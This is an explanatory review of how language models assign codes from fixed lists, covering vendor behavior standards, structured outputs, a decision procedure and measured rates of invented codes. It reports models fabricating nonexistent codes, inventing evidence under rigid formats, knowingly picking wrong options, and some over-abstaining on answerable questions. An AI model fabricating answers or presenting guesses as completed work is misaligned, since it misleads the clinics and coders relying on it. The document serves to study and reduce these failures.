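OpenAI and Anthropic both publish standards for their models' behavior that favor declining here, although applying them to code lists takes some interpretation.

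The October 27, 2025 edition of the Model Spec says that an assistant that can't carry out an instruction "should be explicit about this" and then follow the remaining instructions. It also says that when the required format has no room for an acceptable reply, the assistant should decline within the format if the format allows that, and in plain prose if it doesn't. In OpenAI's example, a user demands a YES or NO answer to whether a private person's phone number starts with a 5. The assistant should decline in a sentence, since either word would disclose something private.

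A developer could object that other parts of the document support the opposite conclusion. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, and a developer's instructions outrank the default rule against lying. When a program will read the output, OpenAI wants the model to keep to the exact format, ask no clarifying questions and proceed despite some ambiguity. On this reading, the model should follow the instruction to "return exactly one code".

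But OpenAI allows only explicit instructions to override the rule against lying, and an instruction to return one code is not an explicit instruction to return a false one. The six-incision note isn't ambiguous either. OpenAI's ranking of answers also supports declining, because it puts "no answer" above both a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. A bare 37765 can't include a hedge, so it would be a confident wrong answer, which ranks lowest.

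Despite the rule on clarifying questions, a developer can let the model ask them by giving it a separate function, which passes the question to the software in a form it can handle. OpenAI includes an example in which the model uses such a function.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to the document on August 18, 2026 clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both are relevant because an instruction to return exactly one code presupposes that a suitable code exists.

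Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*). Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, place honesty under ethics, which generally takes priority over helpfulness when the two conflict, and distinguish helpfulness from "naive instruction-following". The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes a passage closer to the coding case, under which Claude should either do its best on a task it helps with or make clear where it is falling short. It may keep its reasons for declining to itself, but it should be open about not helping. Returning 37765 without comment would fail that standard because the clinic would think the task was done.

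The constitution does not permit a model to decline whenever a case is difficult. Askell and Carlsmith reject "refuse-if-in-doubt" help, and a model that returned NONE for a note with twelve incisions would also fail the clinic. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance*, which presents a set of requests that models should not simply comply with, describes a similar risk in training. Models can learn to reject harmless requests that resemble those they should turn down.

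These documents set goals, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always meet them. A developer who needs the model to decline reliably therefore has to include a way to decline in the output format. Many developers use structured outputs, a feature that makes a model's reply follow a schema, which specifies the fields and their allowed values. Anthropic launched its version in beta on November 14, 2025, and made it generally available on February 4, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025).

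The guarantee covers only the form of the reply. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a guide from the beta period, promises valid JSON, the right field types and no missing required fields. A reply of 37765 meets all these conditions. OpenAI warns in its undated guide, also titled *Structured outputs*, that a model will try to follow the schema even when the input doesn't suit it, which can lead to made-up content. It advises developers to specify what the model should do with such inputs.

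OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature has a built-in refusal, but it won't reliably help when no code fits. According to OpenAI's *Introduction to Structured Outputs*, the model may use it "for safety reasons", and coding a vein operation raises no safety concern. One developer who ran into this limit posted a feature request on OpenAI's forum, *Instruct refusal when using Model response format*, asking for the model to be able to refuse for other reasons, such as an image with nothing in it to extract.

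Until a vendor offers that, developers have to define an escape value themselves. SubQ's *Structured outputs*, a small vendor's guide, recommends fallbacks for missing data, such as entering 0 for a dollar amount that doesn't apply. Nobody can later distinguish that 0 from a real zero. Numbers are an even worse choice in a code field, because a dummy value may also be a valid code. For example, a developer might pick 999999, which individuals are allowed to enter on a US tax return. A word such as NONE can't be confused with a numeric code.

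### A decision procedure

The assistant, or the developer writing its instructions, can go through these steps in order once no specific entry seems to fit:

1. **Check the list's own rule.** Use the version in force on the relevant date. If the rule calls for the most similar entry once other options run out, as in the HS, or for a new element, as in SEC filings, follow it.
2. **Look for a residual code.** Use it if the known facts rule out every specific entry and the residual entry covers the item. Add a description wherever the form has room for one.
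3. **Look for missing information.** If one more fact would settle the code, ask for it. If nobody can supply it, use an "unspecified" code where the list has one that applies.
4. **Decline.** Give the reason and the nearest candidates, marked as rejected. Use the escape value if there is one and a structured refusal if there isn't. Save prose for replies that a person will read.

The six-incision operation gets the residual code, 37799, if the software accepts it. If the note omits the number of incisions, the model can't yet rule out 37765, so it should ask before using 37799. The drug-trafficking indictment goes all the way to the last step, and a full reply could look like this:

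```json
{
  "code": null,
  "status": "no_code_assigned",
  "list": "Civil Nature of Suit, version 3.2",
  "reason": "This is a criminal indictment. The list covers only civil cases.",
  "rejected_candidates": [
    {"code": "625", "why": "Covers civil seizure of property in drug cases"},
    {"code": "890", "why": "Covers civil actions under other statutes"}
  ]
}
```

Listing the rejected candidates saves time for the person who takes over, because they can see which codes were rejected and correct any misreading of the document. The candidates need their own field, with `code` left empty, so that the filing software doesn't pick up 625 and open a civil forfeiture case.

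## Invented codes and other coding errors: kinds, causes and measured rates

Different checks catch different kinds of coding error. A lookup in the official list finds most kinds, but not unsupported codes.

| Error | Check that catches it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed string | Compare the output with the list's format | An index number in a field for a diagnosis code |
| Nonexistent code | Look the code up in every edition of the list | Z99.999W as an ICD-10 code |
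| Retired code | Look the code up in the edition in force, then in older ones | I42.0 for a visit in October 2026 |
| Code from another list or a national extension | Look the code up in the other lists | 787-2, a laboratory code, in place of a SNOMED CT code |
| Unsupported code | Compare the code's entry with the document | A diabetes code for a patient whose blood test the model misread |

Every error in the table except the last produces a fabricated code, because the output is not in the required version of the list. The index numbers come from *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information*. Models in that paper also returned partial codes and added comments that broke the required format. I42.0 is the cardiomyopathy code that became a heading in October 2026.

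GPT-5.2 gave the code 787-2 for "MCV", the average size of a patient's red blood cells. That is the code for MCV in LOINC, a list of laboratory tests, so the model identified the right concept but used a code from the wrong list. It also gave 33728-7 for "MCV", which is LOINC's code for the largest dimension of a tumour.

*Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* describes a model that assigned a diabetes code after mistaking an ordinary hemoglobin result for hemoglobin A1c, a test for diabetes.

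An update to a list can also make a code unsupported without retiring it. The 2022 edition of the Harmonized System (HS) introduced heading 85.24 for flat panel display modules, but the answer key of one tariff coding test set still had a phone's display under 8517.79, parts of phones. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) reports that an expert audit preferred 8524.92, the code given by the paper's own system. Both codes are on the list, so a lookup would have accepted either one. The case also shows that model tests sometimes count an answer as an error because the answer key is wrong.

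### Nonexistent codes from GPT-5.2 and Claude

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, published by Logan Born and six colleagues in November 2026, gives the most detailed measurement of nonexistent codes. They used 272 hospital discharge summaries, 68 of them as the test set, and asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the SNOMED CT code for each medical phrase. They counted a code as nonexistent if it was not in the US edition of March 1, 2025, which was current at the time.

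Each model worked in four settings:

- Phrases supplied: the model received the phrases and only had to provide the codes.
- End to end: the model found the phrases, gave their exact character positions and provided the codes.
- Mention: the model found the phrases and provided the codes, but did not have to count characters.
- Retrieval: the model found the phrases, software looked up the five most similar SNOMED CT entries for each, and the model picked one.

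The first figure in the table is the share of codes in the output that did not exist. The second is the same share with each different code counted only once.

| Setting | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases supplied | 14.3% / 38.2% | 13.6% / 34.5% | 19.3% / 52.5% |
| End to end | 12.2% / 19.5% | 13.6% / 42.2% | 18.8% / 55.0% |
| Mention | 13.6% / 28.3% | 10.9% / 24.9% | 17.8% / 34.5% |
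| Retrieval | 0% / 0% | 0.003% / 0.02% | 0.003% / 0.02% |

Without retrieval, 10.9% to 19.3% of all the codes the models produced did not exist. Counting each distinct code once, the range was 19.5% to 55.0%. It is higher because the models repeated common real codes many times, while most invented codes appeared only once or a few times.

Retrieval almost eliminated nonexistent codes. The two Claude models produced one each, for "leptomeningeal enhancement" (a finding on brain scans) and "foot drop". But F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that it finds), fell from 44% to 61% in the mention setting to between 19% and 23% with retrieval. Precision fell from around 70% to between 16% and 20%. Most of the codes the models picked were real but did not match the reference answers.

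Some of those mismatches were probably close. Born and colleagues also calculated a looser score that gives partial credit for a code with a similar meaning, and every model scored best on it with retrieval. They fixed the number of candidates at five and did not tune the search, so the low F1 applies to one simple retrieval system.

Even without retrieval, real codes that did not match the reference answers were two to four times as common as nonexistent codes. When GPT-5.2 received the phrases, 30% of its codes matched the reference answers, 56% were real but did not match, and 14% did not exist. Real but mismatched codes made up 41% of the codes from Opus and 42% of those from Sonnet.

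The study has a conflict of interest because all seven authors are affiliated with Emtelligent, which sells a competing coding system that helped label the test data. Claude Haiku 4.5 then reviewed the system's labels and flagged 13% of them for removal. The authors acknowledge that this setup favors their product, which scored an F1 of 90%. The bias affects F1 and the mismatch figures, which depend on the labels, but not the share of nonexistent codes, which depends only on the official list.

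The prompts matter more for that share. When the researchers supplied the phrases, they required a numeric code for each one, which left the model no permitted way to decline. The end-to-end and retrieval prompts did allow 000000000 when no code was suitable, but the researchers do not explain whether they counted this answer as a nonexistent code. They also asked for direct answers, because longer reasoning had lowered accuracy in their trials.

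### Why the last digit gives most inventions away

At least 96% of the distinct nonexistent codes in each setting without retrieval also broke SNOMED CT's formatting rules, usually because the check digit was wrong. In 233604007, the code for pneumonia, the check digit is the final 7. The digits 233604 identify the entry, and 00 shows what type of entry it is. Software checks the code with a method named after the mathematician Jacobus Verhoeff:

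1. Read the digits from right to left.
2. Replace each digit with another one from a fixed table. The replacement depends on the digit's position, so the three zeros in the pneumonia code become 1, 5 and 9.
3. Combine the replacements one at a time. A second fixed table takes the result so far and the next replacement, and gives a new one-digit result.
4. Accept the code if the last result is 0.

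For 233604007, the replacements are 7, 1, 5, 0, 9, 3, 3, 6 and 2, and the results are 7, 6, 1, 1, 5, 7, 9, 3 and 0. The last result is 0, so the code passes. If a model gets one digit wrong and writes 233605007, the results are 7, 6, 1, 0, 9, 6, 8, 2 and 4, so the code fails. To pass, the code would have to end in 8 instead of 7.

A model can easily learn what these codes look like, since many are eight or nine digits long and have two zeros before the last digit. But the check digit depends on every other digit, so the model would have to do the calculation above to get it right for an invented code. If it writes a plausible-looking digit instead, that digit will usually be wrong.

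No more than 4% of the distinct nonexistent codes the models produced passed the Verhoeff check-digit test, compared with the 10% expected from random digits. This is consistent with many of them being real codes with one digit changed, because the test catches every single-digit error.

SNOMED CT codes include a check digit, so a program can reject most invented ones without consulting the list. ICD-10-CM, the HS and the federal courts' civil list have no check digits, so a program can detect an invented code that is correctly formatted only by looking it up.

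### What causes the inventions

Models may invent a code when the list has no entry for the phrase. Born and colleagues tested this on the 100 phrases with the highest share of nonexistent codes for each model in each setting. Where the model had found the phrases itself, between 50% and 81% of them had a valid code somewhere in the reference answers.

The remaining phrases may still have had codes. The reference answers leave out drugs, for example, so the antibiotic ciprofloxacin counts as having no code, although SNOMED CT does cover drugs. The results with supplied phrases are stronger evidence, because all of those phrases had a code in the reference answers, yet 14% to 19% of the models' codes did not exist. Missing entries may cause some invented codes, but they can't be the only cause.

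Weak memory of the codes is a more likely explanation. The phrases that most often led to invented codes were mostly abbreviations from blood tests, such as MCV, RDW and WBC. Doctors often write these abbreviations but rarely write the SNOMED CT code next to them. A model's training text could therefore include MCV often enough for the model to learn what it means, but include its code only a few times.

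The reported correlations neither confirm nor rule this out. Models invented codes slightly more often for rarer concepts, but the correlation was only −0.04, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The frequency of the phrase itself made no significant difference. The researchers measured how often concepts occur in 100,000 discharge summaries, which is a poor guide to how often the codes for those concepts appear in the models' training text.

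Tests on smaller lists support the memory explanation. *A Multi-Stage Framework with Taxonomy-Guided Reasoning for Occupation Classification* (Achananuparp and Lim, 2025) tested seven models in October 2024 on a US list of 1,016 occupations. GPT-4o averaged 92% across tasks that matched official titles with codes, some of which included hints or multiple-choice options. It did much worse on ICPC-2, a list of about 1,300 categories for primary care. In *Large language models as medical code selectors* (Anjos de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026), it coded short clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese with an F1 of 43% from memory and 70% to 74% when given search results to choose from. The two tests differ in language and wording as well as in the list, but the second shows that the model could select the right code for many expressions when it could not produce that code from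 memory.

Models invent codes slightly more often for more specific concepts. Born and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 between a concept's depth in SNOMED CT's hierarchy and how often models invented a code for it. For Sonnet, the correlation was 0.12, which still accounts for less than 2% of the variation. In the occupation test, the models were also significantly better at two-digit group codes than at full eight-digit codes. Broad codes are probably easier because they appear more often in training text and have fewer digits to get wrong.

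Models also produce codes from older versions of the list. Without retrieval, 3.6% to 4.7% of the distinct codes were real but retired. Retired codes are counted separately from nonexistent ones, as the results for Amazon's medical coding service show. None of its codes were nonexistent, but 3.5% were retired. Counting every code outside the current list would therefore give somewhat higher rates than those in the table.

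National and corporate extensions, which add an organization's own entries to SNOMED CT, cause a similar problem. Sonnet's end-to-end output included codes from ten extensions. When given the phrases, Opus used codes from two, those of Britain's National Health Service and the US healthcare company Kaiser Permanente. These codes are genuine, but a hospital that uses neither extension may be unable to read them. Training text often gives a code without naming its edition, so a model has little chance to learn which codes belong together.

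None of these studies measured how often a particular code appeared in a model's training data, which would be the most direct test of the memory explanation.

### Early tests of older models

Two studies from 2024 found that language models recalled medical codes poorly. In the larger one, Ali Soroush and colleagues collected more than 27,000 diagnosis and procedure codes from a year of care at a New York hospital system. They gave four models the official description of each code and asked for the code, so every item had a right answer. GPT-4 did best, exactly matching 45.9% of ICD-9-CM codes, 33.9% of ICD-10-CM codes and 49.8% of CPT codes, according to Mount Sinai's *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024).

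The announcement does not give the number of wrong answers that were nonexistent codes, but it describes some unsupported ones. GPT-3.5 returned a code for "other specified adverse effects, not elsewhere classified" when given the description "unspecified adverse effect of anesthesia". The official guidelines include a warning to coders about confusing "unspecified" with "other" in this way.

Lee and Lindsey (2024), in *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?*, tested whether models could recognize fake codes. They made the fakes by slightly altering real codes, for instance by changing the last character, then mixed them with real codes and asked eight models to name the conditions for the real ones only. Seven models gave a name to every fake code, and the eighth, GPT-4, ignored 36% of the fakes. When models only had to pick out the fakes, the best score was 45%.

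This result deserves less weight than it often gets. Most of the scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the test used very few fake codes. The paper's sample query presents A12.01 as a real ICD-10 code, although ICD-10 has no category A12. The tested models date from January 2024 or earlier.

*Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) reports that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, invented 18% of its diagnosis codes at a temperature of 0.7, where the software often picks tokens other than the most likely one. These codes were not in ICD-10. At a temperature of 0, where the software always picks the most likely token, the rate was 9%. Random choice therefore increased the rate of invented codes but did not cause all of them.

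The paper promotes its own system. It reports that two older models, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, also produced codes outside ICD-10, in 8% and 6% of cases. This is odd because developers normally use such models as classifiers, which can only output codes from a fixed set. Perhaps that set did not match the list used for checking.

The other paper, *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, asked GPT-4o to describe 27 photographs of patients using terms from a list of signs of genetic disease. The model produced 117 terms, each with an identifier. Of these, 40 (34%) were not in the list and 67 (57%) had the wrong identifier, though some terms may fall into both groups.

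### Newer models

GPT-5 also invented codes when it worked from memory. In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026) gave the model 100 reports of operations on a type of brain tumour and asked for the German procedure codes. They counted both nonexistent codes and real codes that the model misused.

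| Material given to GPT-5 | Reports coded correctly | Nonexistent or misused codes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 of 100 | 105 |
| The official catalogue | 44 of 100 | 51 |
| Rules for the most common codes | 79 of 100 | 8 |
| Example phrases with their codes | 70 of 100 | 2 |
| All three | 86 of 100 | 6 |

The 662-page official catalogue halved the number of such codes but did not increase the number of correctly coded reports. The rules and examples helped far more, probably because they reduced a huge list to the few codes this operation usually needs. It would be harder for a hospital to write such rules for every operation, so the results may not carry over to a mixed caseload.

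Across all five setups, Lehmann and colleagues found 94 nonexistent codes and 78 misused ones. But the nonexistent codes appeared in about half as many reports, roughly three per affected report. A reviewer who finds one invented code therefore has reason to check the rest of that report.

Nonexistent codes become rare when models choose from search results. Anjos de Almeida and colleagues tested 33 models on 437 clinical expressions, and the share of nonexistent codes was close to zero for most models. The wrong picks were mostly unsupported codes. In 49% of them, the search results included a correct code but the model chose another. In 16%, a correct code existed but the search did not return it. In the other 35%, the expression was too vague for any code, so the model should have returned an empty answer.

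GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 appear to be the newest models with a published rate of nonexistent codes. Later models have only accuracy scores, such as those from Vals AI, which tests models on the ICD-10-CM codes for 2,755 patient records. As of October 29, 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first at 63.6%. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48.5% and 49.8%, about the same as GPT-5.2 (49.8%) and Opus 4.6 (49.1%).

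These scores can't show whether newer models invent fewer codes. Most errors in the test are diagnoses the model left out, so a model could stop inventing codes and still score badly.

### Tariff, financial, tax and court codes

Almost all the measured rates are for medical codes. For US tariff codes, *ATLAS* (Yuvraj and Devarakonda, 2025) tested models on 200 customs rulings. GPT-5 with extended reasoning got the first six digits right in 55.5% of cases and all ten right in 25%. Accuracy thus falls quickly as codes become more specific, but the test does not separate nonexistent codes from real codes for the wrong goods. Kim and colleagues make that distinction, but only for small models.

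Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) warn in *FinTagging* that models may produce invalid XBRL tags for company accounts when the full list is too long to fit in the prompt. The US list has more than 17,000 entries, and even strong models scored close to zero when they had to choose from all of them. An invented tag might be harder to spot than an invented numeric code, because tags such as CashAndDueFromBanks are made of ordinary words.

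*XBRLTagRec* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by having a model describe the figure in words and then matching the description to existing tags. Its first choice was right 86% of the time on the publicly released part of a data set of company filings. Both papers focus on accuracy and don't give a general rate of invented tags.

None of the studies above covers tax activity codes or court case codes, and the medical rates are a poor substitute. The courts' civil list has only 93 codes and fits easily in a prompt, so a model that can see the whole list may rarely invent one. Without the list, it might still return 626 for a drug-trafficking indictment, but there is no measured rate for this error.

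## Why models answer when the right answer is that nothing fits

Weak memory can explain why a model gives a wrong code for an item that has a right one, but it can't explain errors the model makes when the whole list is in the prompt. For example, a prompt might contain all 93 civil nature-of-suit codes, the drug-trafficking indictment and an instruction to return exactly one code, and the model might return 625, the code for civil seizure of property in drug cases.

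The model may have failed to detect that no code fits, perhaps because the indictment and the entry for 625 both concern drugs. Or it may have detected this and guessed anyway, because its training rewarded guessing more than declining to answer. Or it may have detected this but treated the required format as an obligation to return some code.

A developer needs to know which explanation is right because the remedies differ. An escape value such as NONE should help a model that treats the format as binding, but not one that sees a match where there is none. The explanations also predict different replies when only the format changes:

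| Explanation | Prose reply | Form with an escape value | Form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't notice | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |
| Notices but guesses | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |
| Notices but treats the format as binding | Declines | Escape value | Wrong answer |

Changing the format can't show whether a model failed to notice that nothing fits or noticed and guessed anyway. To find out, researchers can read the model's written reasoning, or first check that the model can find the right answer when the list includes it.

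### The same question in three formats

In PhantomFill (July 2026), Usman changed only the format. Thirteen models received social-media posts with counts of likes and replies but without the text of any reply, and had to describe the public reaction. No model could know what people had written. Each model answered in three ways:

- in two to four sentences of prose;
- in a JSON form where every field accepted an escape value, either `insufficient_evidence` or null;
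- in a JSON form with no escape value, which required a sentiment from a fixed menu, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote.

A program scored the forms and counted concrete values in these unanswerable fields as fabrication, while another language model scored the prose. "Fabrication" here means inventing evidence. A sentiment such as "mixed" is one of the form's options, so the equivalent error in a coding system would be choosing a listed code that the evidence doesn't support.

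Usman proposes two metrics. The Coerced Fabrication Rate is the share of replies that contain invented values when the form has no escape value. The Escape Utilization Rate applies when the form has one, and is 100% minus the share of replies that contain invented values. The table gives the share of replies with invented content. The last nine models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The number before the B is roughly the model's size in billions of parameters.

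| Model | Prose | Escape value | No escape value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
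| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 40 trials, except for the two Opus figures for forms, which come from 53.

GPT-5.5 behaved as expected of a model that treats the format as binding. It invented a reaction in one of 40 answers when it could respond in prose, in none when the format included an escape value, and in all of them when the format had no escape value. It could detect that the replies were missing, since it pointed this out in its prose answers.

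Usman's argument that the form itself causes the inventions doesn't fit most of the open-weight models. They invented reactions nearly as often in prose, so the form can't have added much. Eight of the nine invented a reaction in at least 92% of trials even when they could have used the escape value. Only Gemma 4 26B used it fairly often. These results are consistent with a model that doesn't notice that the list has no matching entry, or one that guesses.

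Usman then ran five of the open-weight models with software that blocks any token the form does not permit, so they could not refuse in prose. Even with an escape value available, every trial contained invented answers. In the 203 trials that Usman counts (five models with 40 trials each would make 200), no model used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quote. Two models used it 12 times in all for a fourth field, the level of controversy. Usman concludes that the models could write the escape value but avoided it where using it would have meant giving no answer. That is possible, but a model that had failed to detect the missing replies could also have invented a sentiment and then used the escape value for the level of controversy.

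In an earlier version of the task, where models answered in prose, an instruction not to infer sentiment cut inventions from 39% to 4%, so the models could often recognize the problem when told about it. When the form had no escape value, the same instruction had no effect on four of six models, including GPT-5.5. It stopped Phi-4 from inventing a sentiment, and Opus mostly avoided inventing one with or without it. Usman ran only ten trials per model, and even ten inventions in ten trials are compatible with a true rate of about 72%.

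### Claude models and untranscribed calls

The three Claude models differed from GPT-5.5 and from each other. Haiku invented a reaction in more than half of its prose replies, but never when given the form without an escape value. In all 40 trials with that form, it broke the format and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields honestly. Perhaps the request for an exact quote made the missing replies harder to overlook. Opus broke the format in 39 of 53 trials, while Sonnet usually filled in the form with invented content.

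Usman infers that resistance to a form comes from training rather than a model's size, because Haiku is the smallest of the three and Sonnet did worst. This is plausible, but Usman saw only the models' outputs and had no information about how Anthropic trained them.

Usman calls the practical cost of these broken formats the refusal tax. Only GPT-5.5 with an escape value avoided both inventions and broken formats.

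In a second test, the input was a customer-support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing when it answered in prose or had an escape value. When it had to fill in fields without an escape value, it made up the customer's sentiment in all 20 trials and complaints in three. It never made up a quotation, but wrote "no quote available" instead, which a text field allows and a fixed menu does not.

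None of the Claude models invented anything about the customer in any format, so Sonnet went from 90% with the posts to 0% with the tickets, even though the form was of the same kind. When the ticket did include a transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so they weren't refusing everything.

Usman tested only these two invented situations, in English only. The commercial models ran through their makers' command-line tools, which may add hidden instructions.

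### Removing an answer that the model knows

A model that picks a wrong option may not know the right one. To rule this out, Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, started with questions each model could already solve. They took 1,237 ten-option questions from the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a common test of language models, and dropped 119 that had a faulty answer key or a second defensible answer. One dropped question asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots and listed both 1:04 and 15:60 as options.

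Each model answered the remaining questions three times. Kim and Jung then removed the right option and allowed the model to reply ABSTAIN. The prompt offered 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They tried three instructions:

- Score only: abstaining is allowed, and the model should maximize its expected score.
- Unsure: abstain if unsure.
- None correct: abstain if none of the choices is correct.

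The table shows how often a model picked a wrong option on questions that it had previously answered correctly all three times.

| Model | Score only | Unsure | None correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | – | 19.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |
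| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | – | – | 8.6% |

Even with the clearest instruction, the models picked a wrong option in 8.6% to 45.5% of cases. The lowest figure makes Qwen3-8B look better than it is, because only 77% of its replies to the altered questions were complete and readable. Telling the models that there might be no correct choice helped every model that Kim and Jung tested with all three instructions. Telling them to abstain when unsure helped much less, and made GPT-4.1-mini worse.

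Changing the penalty to −0.5 or −2 moved each model's rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. The test was mild, so this is only weak evidence that penalties have no effect. If a wrong answer loses *x* points and a right one earns 4, guessing gains points on average when the chance of being right is above *x*/(4 + *x*). That threshold is 11% for the smallest penalty and 33% for the largest. Under all the penalties tested, a model should abstain if it has identified every option as wrong and answer if it is confident in its choice. A penalty of 40 points might have had more effect.

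Kim and Jung print two of GPT-5-mini's replies, and in both the model detected that no option matched its answer. In one, it calculated the sum of a series as about 1.58198. The option 1.581 had been removed from the original list, and the model chose 1.618 as the closest remaining one. In the other, it calculated an answer of 3, which it noted was not among the choices. It then cited a related problem whose answer is 6 and concluded that 6 must be the intended answer.

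The format can't explain these two errors, because it allowed ABSTAIN. GPT-5-mini seems to have answered as if the list had to contain the answer and any mismatch was a misprint. But two replies from one model aren't enough to tell how common this is.

Other errors probably occurred because the model hadn't worked out the answer and so couldn't detect that it was missing from the options. When Kim and Jung asked for an answer without written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate rose from 13.6% to 69.5% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 27.6% to 58.4%, but GPT-5-mini's barely changed.

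### Earlier "none of the above" tests

Older models also had trouble rejecting a whole list. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (March 2025) replaced the correct option in four-option questions with "None of the above". The accuracy of one small model, a version of Llama 3 8B that they had trained on ordinary questions, fell from 63.2% to 28.5%, not much better than chance. The average accuracy of 28 other models, tested without that extra training, fell from 73.8% to 35.0%.

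Tam and colleagues did not limit the comparison to questions that a model reliably knew, so part of the drop may come from lucky guesses on the original questions. The drop was smallest in mathematics and largest in business ethics. The researchers suggest that a model can calculate a mathematical answer and then look for it in the list, whereas in ethics it has to judge each option.

Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, checked models' reasoning separately from their choice of option. The correct option in all 300 school mathematics problems was "Something else". GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80% of them but chose "Something else" on only 16.7%. For a small Gemma model, the figures were 54% and 2%. Some models kept recalculating until they reached a number in the list. These models had the right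 answer and still didn't reject the listed options, so failure to solve the problem can't be the reason. GPT-4o, however, chose correctly on 97.7% of the problems.

How a prompt offers the chance to decline also matters. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, gave models five questions about a passage and one shared list of options, from which they had deleted two of the correct answers. The instructions allowed "none" as a reply. Seven of eight open-weight models still answered 87% to 100% of the questions whose correct answers were missing.

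When the same questions appeared one at a time with "none of these" printed among the options, all eleven models gave fewer false answers. Qwen3-32B's rate of false answers fell from 99% to 52%. However, it also began to decline 11% of the questions that did have an answer, up from none, and this over-abstention increased to some degree in nine other models.

### Wrong options that resemble the right one

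If models fail to notice that nothing fits, they should do worse when the wrong options are close to the item. Results from image recognition support this. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that two models asked to identify birds and dogs chose "None of the above" in only 3% to 34% of cases after researchers removed the correct name. When the remaining options came from unrelated subjects, they chose it almost every time.

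*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) includes a legal task that is closer to coding. Munot tested three "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The models read the facts of a case from the European Court of Human Rights and chose which of ten articles of the human rights convention had been violated. In 153 cases, the correct answer was none of them. With "none of the above" on the list, Jev chose it in 37% of these cases, GPT-6 Luna Decisions in 17% and Liquid d1 in 7%. Without that option, the models gave the article they ranked highest an average probability of 83% to 87%.

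The same models chose "none of the above" in 93% to 100% of cases when the other options were random. Those lists came from different tasks, choosing software tools and finding relevant passages, so they differed in more than how close the options were to being right. The legal task is also hard for people, because every case involved an alleged violation that judges had to rule on. But the large difference suggests that these models can reject an obviously irrelevant list but often can't reject one that is nearly right.

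GPT-6 Luna Decisions can also refuse to answer. It did so for 46% of the lists of random options but only about 4% of most other lists, which is further evidence that it detects obvious mismatches.

### Do tests teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute guessing to the way developers score their models. They first make a separate statistical argument about initial training on text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this training, because birthdays follow no pattern it could use to work them out. The same should apply to rare codes, which are also largely arbitrary.

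Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this:

1. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".
2. If the model's best guess has probability *p* of being correct, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0.
3. Guessing is therefore better whenever *p* is above 0, however small it is.
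4. Developers choose and adjust models to score well on these tests, so the models learn to guess.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. It proposes that tests state a confidence target *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 9 points for a target of 90% and would be 19 points for the clinic's threshold of 95%.

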